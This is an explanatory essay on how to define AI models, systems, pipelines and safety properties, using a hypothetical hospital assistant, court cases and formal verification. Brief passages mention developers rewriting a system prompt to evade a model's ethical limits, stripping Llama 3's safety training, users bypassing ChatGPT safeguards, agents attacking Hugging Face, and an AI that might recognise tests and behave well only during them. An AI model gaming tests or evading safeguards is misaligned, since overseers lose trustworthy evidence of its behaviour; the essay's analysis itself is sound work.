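Sun and colleagues are less consistent about filters. They say a filter with trained parameters may be part of the model, but elsewhere they call output filters system-level components. Their rule for adapters suggests a better answer. A filter trained to recognise dangerous medical advice would work just as well on a different chatbot, so it is a second model inside the same system.

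They assign data to the model or the system according to when the product uses it. Training data belongs to the model because it shapes the parameters, while data that the product looks up during use belongs to the system. When the hospital's assistant recommends the wrong drug, the problem is in the model if the cause is advertising in its training text, and in the system if the cause is an allergy missing from the patient's record.

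Sun and colleagues cite Sharkey and colleagues (2024), who hold that a model can also be a system if the system has no other parameters. Sun and colleagues reply that a model in isolation has no contact with an environment. Recital 97 supports their view, as does the fact that a file of weights on a disk does nothing until someone runs it.

### Packages and modifications

Companies usually sell a model together with filters and a system prompt, and often call the whole package a "model". OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but has used "system card" since GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind still used "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although the document also covered safety filters in the product. Sun and colleagues argue that a packaged model is still a model, so a company whose package contains one still has the duties of a model provider.

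Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have to reduce the risks these models pose, and the EU's code of practice suggests input and output filters, which are outside the model, as one way to do it. The line between model and system therefore helps identify who has a duty, but it does not limit a model provider to changing the weights.

The distinction between a model and a system doesn't show when a modified model becomes a new one. Under the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, a modification may create a new model if it uses at least a third as much computation as the original training. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

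Suppose the hospital trained an adapter on its own clinical notes. The training would use far less computation than that, so the hospital would probably not become a model provider, even if the adapter greatly changed the model's behaviour. Small changes can have that effect. Sun and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Dmitrii Volkov on removing the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 in minutes.

Hacker and Holweg (2025), whose proposal Sun and colleagues discuss, would classify modifications by how substantial they are. They consider new system prompts, retrieval databases and light fine-tuning insubstantial, and heavy fine-tuning and the deliberate removal of safeguards substantial. Sun and colleagues object that this only leaves people to argue over what "substantial" means, and that one must know what the model is before asking how much someone has changed it. They are right, but their own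 definition establishes only that an adapter changes the model and a new system prompt does not. The hospital needs to know whether it has become a provider, and it cannot determine that from the definition.

### Three disputes

Sun and colleagues apply their definitions to three legal disputes. The definitions make each dispute easier to describe, but they would not have changed the outcome of any of them.

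Two developers launched **AlienChat**, a Chinese companionship app, in 2023 using another company's language model. According to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026), it had 116,000 registered users when police detained the developers in April 2024. Investigators sampled 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of them as obscene. In September 2025 a district court in Shanghai convicted the developers of producing obscene materials for profit. One received four years in prison and the other eighteen months.

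The defendants argued that the model could already write sexual content and that their app merely exposed this ability. Their lawyer said they had edited the system prompt to make the characters livelier and more human. The court found that they had written and revised the prompt to get around the model's ethical limits. It also found that the app's output was highly controllable and predictable, and that the developers had real control over it, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地首宗AI陪聊App涉黃案二審未宣判，開發者及營運者一審判囚4年及1年6個月* (2026).

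Sun and colleagues' definitions lead to the same result, because a system prompt belongs to the system and the defendants had built the system. They could still help a court decide what evidence to ask for. The court could compare the app with the same model running without the developers' prompt to see how much of the obscene material was due to the prompt.

The appeal ended on 3 December 2026, when a higher court in Shanghai changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene materials for profit but kept both sentences, according to the Beijing News reporter 刘 (2026) in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*. Police and prosecutors had disagreed since the investigation over whether the developers had produced the material, disseminated it or done both. Defining "AI model" does little to settle this disagreement, since the developers could have produced or disseminated the material through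 the system.

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily restricted ChatGPT, partly because it found that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train the model. OpenAI restored the service the next month, after giving users more information and more rights over their data. It did not say publicly whether it had removed any personal data from the training material or the model.

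So the Garante had restricted a system partly because of how OpenAI had trained a model. The distinction made little practical difference because OpenAI provided both. If a separate Italian company had run the chatbot on OpenAI's model, the Garante could have ordered that company to improve its privacy notice, but only OpenAI could have retrained the model. Sun and colleagues' definitions would have made it clearer whom to address, but not what to do about personal data that nobody can cleanly remove from the weights.

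The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million over four alleged violations. Only one, the legal basis for training, was about the model. The others concerned an unreported data breach, poor information for users and missing age checks. A court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 for reasons unrelated to these violations. According to Diritto.it's *OpenAI, annullata la sanzione del Garante privacy*, the judges held that the case should have passed to the Irish authority, which had recognised OpenAI's Irish company as its EU base before the Garante imposed the fine.

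Clearview AI, an American company, sells a search engine for faces. It collects photographs from public websites, converts each face into a list of numbers and stores the lists in a database. By 2024, the database covered more than 50 billion facial images. When a customer uploads a photograph, the software converts that face too and searches the database for a match. Clearview argued that its recognition algorithm was a neutral component, separate from the database.

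Clearview's 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union followed that distinction. Without admitting liability, Clearview agreed not to give most private organisations access to the database, and to give nobody in Illinois access for five years. It could still sell the algorithm without the database. Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia decided that the lists of numbers were themselves biometric data about identifiable people, and Clearview may not operate there.

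Under Sun and colleagues' definitions, Clearview's algorithm is the model and its database is another part of the system. The American settlement already separated the two, and the other authorities based their decisions on privacy law, so the definitions would not have changed either result. But the definitions do weaken Clearview's claim that the algorithm is neutral. Sun and colleagues treat questions about training data as questions about the model, and Clearview trained its system on as many as three billion images, so a customer who buys only the algorithm is still buying something Clearview made from other people's photographs.

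### One model, many agents

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps, usually with tools and memory. Sun and colleagues class agents as AI systems because each combines a model with other components and interacts with an environment. This classification works well for a single agent.

Suppose the hospital runs forty copies of its assistant, one for each ward, and the copies share a file of notes and a program for ordering drugs. All the copies use the same weights, so there is still only one model. Each copy is a system, with its own interface and instructions. The forty copies together are also a system, because the hospital has connected them and Sun and colleagues allow one system to contain another.

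An investigator could reach different conclusions depending on whether she examined the model or the whole system. Say the surgical ward's copy of the model records a patient's weight as 150 pounds but leaves out the unit. The intensive care copy reads the number as kilograms and recommends more than twice the right dose. The number was accurate and the arithmetic was correct, so if the investigator tested the model on complete records, she might find nothing wrong. She would have to look at how the copies shared their notes to see why the patient got the wrong dose.

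In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under Sun and colleagues' definitions, the unit to judge could be the model, one agent or the whole group. It is more useful here to follow their advice to regulators and ask whether something is a separate unit that a particular person or company controls.

On that approach, the right unit to judge depends on who could have prevented the fault. Only the developer can retrain the model, so it makes sense to judge the model when every copy would make the same mistake in any hospital. The hospital decides how many copies to run and what they share, so it should be responsible for the group. A single copy is worth judging separately if someone has given it different instructions or tools from the others.

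Sun and colleagues leave open how to classify tools, but tools can also be classified by who controls them. The hospital supplies the program for ordering drugs and can take it away, so the program is best seen as part of the system. A public website that an agent consults belongs to the agent's environment, because the hospital doesn't control the site's content.

This approach works less well when agents belong to different organisations. The hospital's agent might order medicine from a wholesaler's agent, and the two might agree on the wrong drug even though each followed its own instructions. Neither organisation controls both agents. If the European Commission's draft rule on linked AI systems applied, the two agents would count as one system, and the hospital and the wholesaler would have to work out which of them was the system's provider.

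## What is an AI pipeline?

Engineers use "pipeline" to mean the steps an AI system takes from receiving a question, such as a doctor's, to displaying the answer. They also use it to mean the process of building the model, from collecting data to releasing the result. A company can therefore truthfully say that it has checked its whole pipeline when it has checked only one of the two. Policy documents use the terms "lifecycle" and "value chain" for overlapping sets of steps.

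### Four meanings

In *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2024) use "pipeline" to mean a running system of modules arranged in sequence, each taking the previous one's output as its input. This definition excludes everything that happened before the system started running, including the model's training.

Machine learning engineers more often use "pipeline" to mean the sequence of steps that produces a model. *Machine Learning Pipeline for Software Engineering* (2025) lists these as collecting data, cleaning it and selecting its useful features, training the model, validating it on unseen data, and deploying and monitoring it. *An Empirical Study of Library Usage and Dependency in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2022) describes a version from Microsoft with nine stages, including data labelling. *The Art and Practice of Data Science Pipelines* (2021) points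 out that the names of the stages are not standard. "Deployment" usually means putting a model into service, but in *Using Small Language Models to Reverse-Engineer Machine Learning Pipelines Structures* (2026) it covers any code that applies a trained model to new data. This second meaning of "pipeline" covers only the work of building, deploying and monitoring the model, so it excludes the hospital's filters, its patient database and the doctor.

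A lifecycle covers the whole system until its retirement. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists planning and design, data collection, building or adapting a model, testing, deployment, operation and retirement. It says these phases often repeat and need not come in order. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023), also known as ISO/IEC 5338, does not prescribe a particular lifecycle. It allows stages to repeat or run backwards, and separate organisations to own them. It recommends testing after release even for a model that has stopped learning, because the incoming data may change.

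ISO/IEC (2023) also has a standard for the data lifecycle, ISO/IEC 8183, with separate stages for decommissioning the data and decommissioning the system. The hospital would need both, because switching off the assistant does not delete the patient records the hospital copied for it. But a lifecycle still describes only one system, so a chip factory that supplies thousands of systems is not a stage in any of their lifecycles.

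The factory does belong to the value chain. *The Ethics of AI Value Chains* (Attard-Frost and Widder, 2023) defines a value chain as the structure through which people and organisations provide resources to AI systems and receive resources from them. The paper contrasts this with a supply chain, in which goods move only from producer to consumer. In a value chain, money and knowledge also flow back.

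Not everyone keeps to that distinction. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI supply chain as a network in which feedback loops are common, which is close to what Attard-Frost and Widder mean by a value chain. Under either name, a map of firms leaves out how the product works. It would show that the hospital buys its model from a developer, but not that the output filter runs after the model.

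### The formula, and what breaks it

Chen and colleagues start with a general formula for an AI system:

S = {M₁, M₂, …, Mₙ}, with connections gᵢⱼ in G

Each M is a module, which need not use AI. G is the system's topology, meaning the full set of connections, and gᵢⱼ means that information flows from module i to module j. A pipeline is the special case in which each module connects only to the next:

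S = M₁ → M₂ → … → Mₙ

The hospital assistant fits this form quite well:

input filter → record retrieval → language model → output filter → doctor's screen

The model needs both the doctor's question and the patient's record. If the input filter sends the question straight to the model, G contains a connection from M₁ to M₃ and the system is no longer a pipeline. The hospital can avoid this by having the retrieval step pass on the question with the record.

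Tool calls are harder to describe as a chain. Suppose the model reads the record, asks the database for the latest kidney test, reads the result and asks for an earlier one to compare. Information now flows from M₃ to M₂ as well as from M₂ to M₃. An engineer could write each round as a new step, but the number of rounds depends on the patient, so nobody can write the chain down in advance. Chen and colleagues justify the simple form by noting that real applications typically arrange their modules in sequence, which describes a basic chatbot better than it describes an agent.

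The doctor can also create a loop. If the answer shows that the assistant used an old weight, she might correct the record and ask again. Chen and colleagues treat human supervision as a safeguard that monitors the system and can override it, but a doctor who edits the record has a different role because she supplies part of the input.

All of these are still systems under the general formula, since G can contain any connection. Retraining is harder to fit in because the system's output can change M₃ itself. ISO/IEC gives retraining on more representative data as a typical feature of an AI system's lifecycle. If doctors accept the assistant's drafts, the drafts enter the patients' notes, and a developer may later train a new version on those notes. A wrong dose that several doctors accepted could then become an example of what doctors prescribe, and results from testing the old M₃ may not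 apply to the new one.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) draws the whole process as a loop, from data to model to agent to action and back to new data. Cen and colleagues point out that nothing in a loop is clearly upstream or downstream of anything else. An investigator who asks where the wrong dose started may find that the model learned it from the notes, where it had come from the model's own output.

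### Three filters in a row

Chen and colleagues compare a pipeline to the Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which each defence is a slice with holes and harm occurs only when the holes line up. Safety engineers call this use of layered defences defence in depth. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* suggested "independent and overlapping" layers for general-purpose AI, and compared them to combining vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infection. How well the strategy works depends heavily on whether the layers are independent.

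Suppose the hospital screens requests with three filters, each of which misses 10% of bad requests. If their failures are independent, 0.1% of bad requests get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that 5% of bad inputs get past all three filters, perhaps because the filters were trained on similar examples that lacked a certain trick. Each filter still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 5.3% of the remaining inputs (5 out of every 95). If the filters fail independently on those, the total share of bad inputs that gets past all three is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 5%.

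| Out of 10,000 bad inputs | Independent failures | 500 inputs defeat every filter |
|---|---|---|
| Get past the first filter | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Get past the second | 100 | 526 |
| Get past the third | 10 | 501 |

An engineer who tested each filter separately would measure the same 10% miss rate in both cases. But in the right-hand column, the second filter misses more than half of the bad inputs that reach it and the third misses 95%, because the earlier filters have already removed the ones that are easy to catch. A fourth filter of the same kind would stop about one more input in 10,000.

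Replacing the third filter with one that fails for different reasons would help much more, even if the new filter were fairly poor. If it missed 30% of bad inputs, independently of the other filters, only about 158 would get through. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) similarly argues that researchers should often prefer a safety technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails when the others do. In its example, ten techniques each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail at once in one in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, and in 10% of cases if the failures always coincide.

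These figures also assume that bad inputs arrive at random. An attacker who finds one of the 500 can keep using it.

Nobody seems to have measured how often the safety filters in a deployed product fail together, but related evidence suggests that such failures are rarely independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people separately wrote programs to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. It also cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues of code from twelve AI models, in which combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half the reliability gain expected from independent failures.

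*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of three language models from different companies and found an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Coding and forecasting are different tasks from filtering, and some of these models are now old, so the numbers do not apply to the hospital. Still, a company that multiplies its filters' miss rates together should have to show that the filters' misses are independent.

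### Why safe steps can make an unsafe chain

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves limits on what anyone can infer about a chain from its parts. If a chain has m steps and step i works with probability pᵢ, the probability that they all work is at most the smallest pᵢ and at least the sum of the pᵢ minus (m − 1). For example, if a chain must retrieve a record, draft an answer and display it, and each step works 90% of the time, the chain works between 70% and 90% of the time. If the steps fail independently, it works about 73% of the time. A shared cause of failure would raise that figure, because the steps would fail on the same occasions.

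The effect is reversed for filters, since the hospital needs only one of them to work. By the same limits, applied to misses, three filters that each miss 10% of bad inputs could together let through anywhere from 0% to 10% of them. Separate test results cannot narrow this range, so the filters have to be tested together.

A pipeline can lack a property, such as fairness, even when every stage has it. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, consider a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally good and have the same chance of being hired, but the company always hires Ana alongside a star and Ben alongside weaker colleagues. Ben will be promoted every time he is hired, and Ana never will. An auditor who examined each stage alone would find that the first gave them equal chances and the second rewarded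 merit. Dwork and colleagues show that such unfairness can be arbitrarily large with only two stages, and conclude that the design of one stage has to take account of the other. Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, also found that fair stages may not make a hiring process fair, but identified conditions under which they do.

Dangerous combinations are a familiar problem in physical engineering. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, where every reading can be within its own limit while the machine as a whole is unsafe. Similarly, if the hospital's output filter only compared each dose with a maximum, it would pass two blood thinners at permitted doses, although together they could cause a patient to bleed.

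### Which harms each meaning brings into view

| Harm | Where it comes into view | What the running chain shows |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous dose gets past the filters | Running chain | The dose itself |
| Someone poisons the training data | Building sequence | Strange answers with no visible cause |
| Patient records outlive the system | Lifecycle | Nothing, because the chain has stopped |
| Data labellers work in poor conditions | Value chain | Nothing |
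| Training and running the model use energy and water | Value chain | Nothing |

Chen and colleagues count poisoned data as an AI safety problem and trace it to data preparation and training. Their formula for a pipeline includes neither step, so they need a separate account of the lifecycle to discuss poisoned data.

The building sequence includes data labelling only as an operation on data, so it leaves out how much the labellers are paid. It also leaves out energy and water. Attard-Frost and Widder note that even much of the work on AI supply chains omits these, along with the minerals in the hardware, because that work follows the flow of data.

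A wide scope does not guarantee that anyone will look for these harms. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) addresses companies across the value chain. According to the law firm Freshfields, these include data providers, hardware manufacturers, cloud companies and investors, and each business has to identify and prioritise its own risks. OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, welcomed the approach but complained that the text does not identify the many human and environmental risks of AI. The guidance could therefore cover a chip manufacturer without listing the harms the company should check for.

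### The case for each

The best argument for the narrow meaning is that people can test a pipeline defined this way, while no comparable test exists for a value chain. The hospital can send 10,000 bad requests through the whole pipeline and count how many produce a harmful answer. That count includes harmful answers caused by any shared weakness the requests trigger, even if nobody knows what the weakness is.

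But the test reveals little about causes. If the assistant recommends wrong doses because of something in its training text, the hospital cannot inspect that text to find the cause. It can add another filter, but every other hospital that uses the model will still have the same fault. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) points out that spreading development over several firms also makes it less clear who is responsible for quality.

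Cen and colleagues have tried to map the wider network. They used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 organisations. The map can show which firms many others depend on, and so where one failure might spread. But the search started from 36 large model providers, and public documents omit private deals, so coverage is thinner away from those providers. The map's basic unit is the organisation, so it can include a labelling company without showing how that company treats its workers.

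Lifecycle standards offer something in between. To conform to ISO/IEC 5338, an organisation must carry out every process the standard lists or document why one does not apply. An auditor can check this, but would learn only that the hospital has a procedure for testing the assistant, not how many dangerous doses get through. ISO/IEC also acknowledges that the terms on which a buyer accepts a training dataset are very difficult to formalise, so the standard is weaker where poisoned data would enter.

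It makes sense to use the narrow meaning for claims about how often a system fails, and the wider ones for finding out why it fails and who else it harms. A pipeline's miss rate should be measured end to end on the running chain. If the developer retrains the model on the hospital's notes, the hospital has to measure the miss rate again.

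## What is a safety property?

The hospital has to decide what counts as a failure before it can measure how often its assistant fails. Computer scientists call a requirement on a program's behaviour a "property", and since the 1970s they have distinguished safety properties from liveness properties. A safety property in this sense need not involve harm. For example, "the assistant never prints the word 'purple'" is a safety property, but "every patient who needs a surgeon eventually gets one" is a liveness property.

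### Safety and liveness

When several processes run at once, their steps can interleave in so many orders that nobody can test them all. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, wanted to prove such programs correct instead, and argued that this means proving two types of property. A safety property states that "something will not happen", and a liveness property states that something must happen. (The familiar slogan "nothing bad happens" came later.)

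In Lamport's example, one process puts messages into a store that holds up to b of them, and another takes them out. The safety property is that the number of messages in the store never falls below 0 or rises above b. Lamport proved it by finding conditions that hold at the start and that no step of either process can make false. *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024) describes safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

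Lamport made the idea of safety rigorous in 1984. Alpern and Schneider did the same for liveness in *Defining Liveness* (1985) and defined safety slightly differently. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. If a run stops, they treat its last state as repeating forever. A property P is the set of runs that meet a requirement. A program has the property if every run it can produce is in P.

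P is a safety property if, for every run σ:

σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ≥ 0 ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P

Here σᵢ is the first i states of σ, and σᵢβ is the run made up of those states followed by the infinite sequence β. If a run breaks the requirement, it does so by some definite point, and nothing afterwards can undo the violation.

P is a liveness property if, for every finite sequence of states α:

∃β: αβ ∈ P

So whatever has happened so far, the run can still meet the requirement.

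The requirement that the hospital's assistant never recommends a dose above the limit is a safety property. If the limit is 500 mg and the assistant recommends 800 mg in its fourth answer, the run has violated the requirement at that point. It remains a violation even if the assistant corrects itself in the next answer, or the doctor ignores the dose and no patient is hurt.

"The assistant eventually refers the case to a clinician" is a liveness property. After fifty answers without a referral, the assistant could still refer the case in the fifty-first, so a program monitoring the conversation can never be certain that the assistant has broken the requirement. The patient could die in the meantime, so a requirement can matter for safety in the ordinary sense without being a safety property in the formal sense.

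The hospital can solve this problem by setting a deadline. "The assistant refers the case within three turns" is a safety property because once the third turn has passed without a referral, no later referral can meet the requirement. However, a referral on the fourth turn counts as a violation even if it comes early enough to help the patient. "The assistant never closes a case without referring it" is also a safety property and needs no deadline, but an assistant that never closed any cases would satisfy it.

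Some requirements combine safety and liveness. Suppose the assistant must eventually refer the case and must not recommend a drug before it does. Recommending a drug before the referral violates the safety part, and never referring the case violates the liveness part. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

To prove this, take any property P, and let P′ contain every run that, at each point, could still have continued into a run in P. P′ is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L contain all runs except those in P′ but not in P. The runs in both P′ and L are then exactly the runs in P.

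The last step is to show that L is a liveness property, which means that any unfinished run has a continuation in L. If the run has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside P′ and therefore in L, which contains everything outside P′.

The theorem is useful because safety and liveness properties need different proofs. To prove a safety property, an engineer looks for a condition that every step preserves, as Lamport did. To prove a liveness property, she looks for a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever, such as the number of questions left on a checklist before referral. An engineer who can do both can in principle prove any requirement that each run meets or fails regardless of other runs.

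### Requirements that compare runs

Some important requirements can only be checked by comparing runs. Suppose the hospital requires the assistant to treat two patients alike if they differ only in ethnicity. The assistant recommends 500 mg for a white patient and 250 mg for a Black patient whose record is otherwise identical. Neither run is wrong on its own, since one fair assistant might recommend 500 mg for both patients and another might recommend 250 mg for both. A property of individual runs that every fair assistant satisfied would therefore have to allow both runs, so it would also allow the unfair assistant, whose runs are these two.

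Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, deal with such cases by judging the whole set of runs that a system can produce. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by its set of runs T. The hospital's requirement becomes:

for all runs t and t′ in T, if the records match except for ethnicity, the recommendations match

Clarkson and Schneider extend the definition of safety to hyperproperties. A violation is then a finite set of unfinished runs that breaks the hyperproperty however those runs continue and whatever other runs are added. In the hospital's case, two runs are enough to show a violation.

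Clarkson and Schneider show that an engineer can check such a requirement by running two copies of a system side by side, treating the pair as one system, and proving an ordinary safety property of the pair. An auditor can do something similar by giving the assistant two records that differ only in ethnicity. This test would miss bias that works through something else in the record, such as a postcode.

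Clarkson and Schneider developed the idea for computer security, where a typical requirement is that secret information must not affect what an ordinary user sees. In the hospital's requirement, ethnicity corresponds to the secret. Finkbeiner (2025) points out in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* that robustness also involves comparing runs. For example, to know whether stickers on a stop sign disrupt a driverless car's behavior, an engineer has to compare what the car does with and without them.

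Language models complicate the comparison because their output is usually partly random. The assistant might recommend different doses for the same record on different runs, so a mismatch between two patients could be due to chance. A fairer requirement would compare how often the assistant recommends each dose for each group of patients, but checking it takes many runs.

A system can also lose a hyperproperty through an update that only removes some of its possible runs. Suppose the assistant chooses at random between 250 mg and 500 mg for every patient, so the possible doses do not depend on ethnicity. An update then makes it always give 500 mg to white patients and 250 mg to Black patients. The updated assistant does nothing the old one could not have done, but the possible doses now depend on ethnicity. The hospital would therefore have to check for fairness again even after an update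 that only restricted what the assistant could do. An ordinary property cannot fail this way, because removing runs cannot introduce a bad one.

A requirement on an average is also a hyperproperty. If the assistant must answer within one second on average across all its runs, a slow run is acceptable as long as enough others are fast. No finite set of runs can prove a violation, because later runs might bring the average down.

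| Requirement | Kind | What would prove a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Never recommends a dose above the limit | Safety | One run, up to the excessive dose |
| Eventually refers the case to a clinician | Liveness | No finite record |
| Refers the case within three turns | Safety | One run, up to the end of the third turn |
| Treats two patients alike if they differ only in ethnicity | Safety hyperproperty | Two runs |
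| Answers within one second on average across all runs | Liveness hyperproperty | No finite set of runs |

### Prohibited outputs and runtime requirements

Chen and colleagues, who defined a pipeline as a chain of modules, use two principles to define AI safety for language models. They treat the system as a function that turns inputs from a set X into outputs in a set Y. Principle I requires that Y contain nothing from a set Z of prohibited outputs:

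Y ∩ Z = ∅

Under Principle II, the system's state must meet a set of requirements Rₜ at every moment t. These requirements can change over time because the system's effects may build up as people keep using it.

Chen and colleagues also use a hospital assistant as an example. Under Principle I, it must not give instructions for self-harm, make discriminatory statements about patients or suggest treatments that contradict approved clinical guidelines. Under Principle II, it must explain its uncertainty and pass a case to a human when the case triggers a safety filter.

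Both principles describe safety properties in the formal sense, at least if an observer can tell from the system's state whether it meets Rₜ. A single violation is permanent, whether it is a prohibited output under Principle I or a moment outside the requirements under Principle II. Neither principle can express "eventually refers the case" without a deadline, but this matters little for a hospital, which would want a deadline anyway.

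Chen and colleagues then distinguish three layers of safety. Each layer includes the one before it and prohibits more.

| Layer | What it adds | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI | Prohibits failures of the system's normal function | The assistant invents a test result |
| Responsible AI | Prohibits outputs that conflict with ethical norms, and requires transparency and explainability | The assistant reveals another patient's diagnosis |
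| Ecosystemic Safe AI | Prohibits outcomes that harm the wider network of people and systems around AI | A staff member uses the assistant to write a fake public health warning |

The three layers add the prohibitions Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃ in turn, so the prohibited set grows from Z₁ to Z₁ ∪ Z₂ and then to Z₁ ∪ Z₂ ∪ Z₃. Chen and colleagues define AI safety as making systems satisfy all three layers. This definition is so broad that an assistant would violate AI safety by getting the visiting hours wrong, because factual errors already belong to Z₁.

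Bias does not fit well into a list of prohibited outputs. Chen and colleagues put biased content in Z, which works for an insult but not for the Black patient's 250 mg, because that recommendation looks ordinary until someone compares it with the white patient's 500 mg. One measure they suggest for bias is the gap between demographic groups, which nobody can calculate from a single output, so the requirement they want here is a hyperproperty.

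The ecosystemic layer has a related problem, because it prohibits harmful outcomes, and whether an output leads to harm depends on where it is used. The same public health warning would do no harm in a training exercise for nurses. Chen and colleagues rate misuse and disinformation as severe and hard to control, and say that technical safeguards alone cannot fully address them. That is a good reason to doubt that restricting outputs can define this layer.

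### Can a language model satisfy Principle I?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in it. Suppose a prohibited answer is ten tokens long and the model assigns each of them a probability of 1 in 1,000 at its step. The whole answer then has a probability of 1 in 10³⁰, so nobody would ever expect to see it, even if the model wrote a million answers a day.

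Principle I still fails because it requires the answer to be impossible. Apart from rounding, the standard way of calculating these probabilities never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. If the system samples from the full vocabulary, it can therefore produce any string within its length limit. Such a model can satisfy Principle I only if Z is empty or contains only strings that are too long to produce.

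Developers can avoid this result by making the system always choose the most likely token or discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Many strings then become impossible for a given input, but there are too many possible inputs for anyone to check them all.

A filter at the end of the pipeline is a better solution because it can guarantee that the system never outputs certain strings, whatever the model writes. If the filter blocks every answer containing "800 mg", no doctor will see those characters, but the model could still write "two 400 mg tablets", which is the same dose. To catch that, the filter has to interpret the answer, and an engineer would then have to prove that the filter interprets every answer correctly.

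Even a perfect filter would need to know the context, because a dose that suits a healthy adult can harm a patient with failing kidneys. If the hospital puts "Take 500 mg every eight hours" in Z, the assistant cannot help the healthy adult, and if it leaves the sentence out, the assistant can harm the other patient. Chen and colleagues allow Z to differ between systems, but that doesn't solve the problem because both patients use the same system.

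Whether an answer is harmful depends partly on facts that are in neither the input nor the output. Prohibiting combinations of input and output is still much better than prohibiting outputs alone, because the sentence is then prohibited only when the patient's record shows poor kidney function. But if her kidneys have failed since her last blood test, the answer fits the record and still harms her.

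### From "never" to "rarely"

Because it is so hard to establish that a language model never gives a harmful answer, the hospital might instead require that no more than, for example, 1 answer in 1,000 is harmful. Like the requirement on average response time, this applies to the whole set of runs, and testers can only gather statistical evidence for it.

Suppose the true failure rate is p and the hospital runs n independent tests. The probability of seeing no failures is:

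(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.05. A system that failed more often than 1 time in 1,000 would therefore have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, the bound after n tests without a failure is 3/n.

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean 1,000 failures a day for a product that handles a million queries a day. The tests do not rule out that many failures, though the true number may be much lower, perhaps zero.

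| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures per day at a million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1 in 100 | Up to 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | Up to 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | Up to 100 |
| 3,000,000 | About 1 in a million | Up to 1 |

Most hospitals could not run three million tests if doctors had to judge whether each answer is harmful. A single failure among the 3,000 tests would also have weakened the result, raising the upper bound to about 1.6 in 1,000.

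*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with a driverless car. If the car drives a million miles without the test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles, according to the paper. But a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. Reaching the usual 95% confidence would take about three million miles without a failure.

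The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble actual use. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars once they get used to them, which would make the earlier miles weaker evidence about the later ones. Similarly, doctors may ask the assistant harder questions as they come to trust it. If the hospital's 3,000 tests are 30 questions with 100 rewordings each, the tests are not independent and the true bound is much weaker.

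Adversarial users weaken the inference more, because they choose their queries to cause failures. Suppose a strange phrase makes the assistant ignore its instructions but appears in only one in ten million ordinary queries. The hospital would almost certainly miss it in 3,000 random tests, but an attacker who found it could make the assistant fail nearly every time. If such attackers sent 0.1% of a million daily queries, they could cause about 1,000 failures a day, even if the assistant never failed for anyone else.

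So the upper bound holds for the kind of user that the tests imitate, but we can infer almost nothing from it about a determined attacker. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Hiring people to attack the system before release helps, but outside attackers may be more skilled. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that a future AI system might recognise tests and behave well only during them, in which case more tests of the same kind would not help.

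### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, conclude that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in the most dangerous systems. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the rate later fell below 0.4% per decade, which they attribute to a deeper theory of civil engineering. They want a comparable theory for AI and call their approach "guaranteed safe AI".

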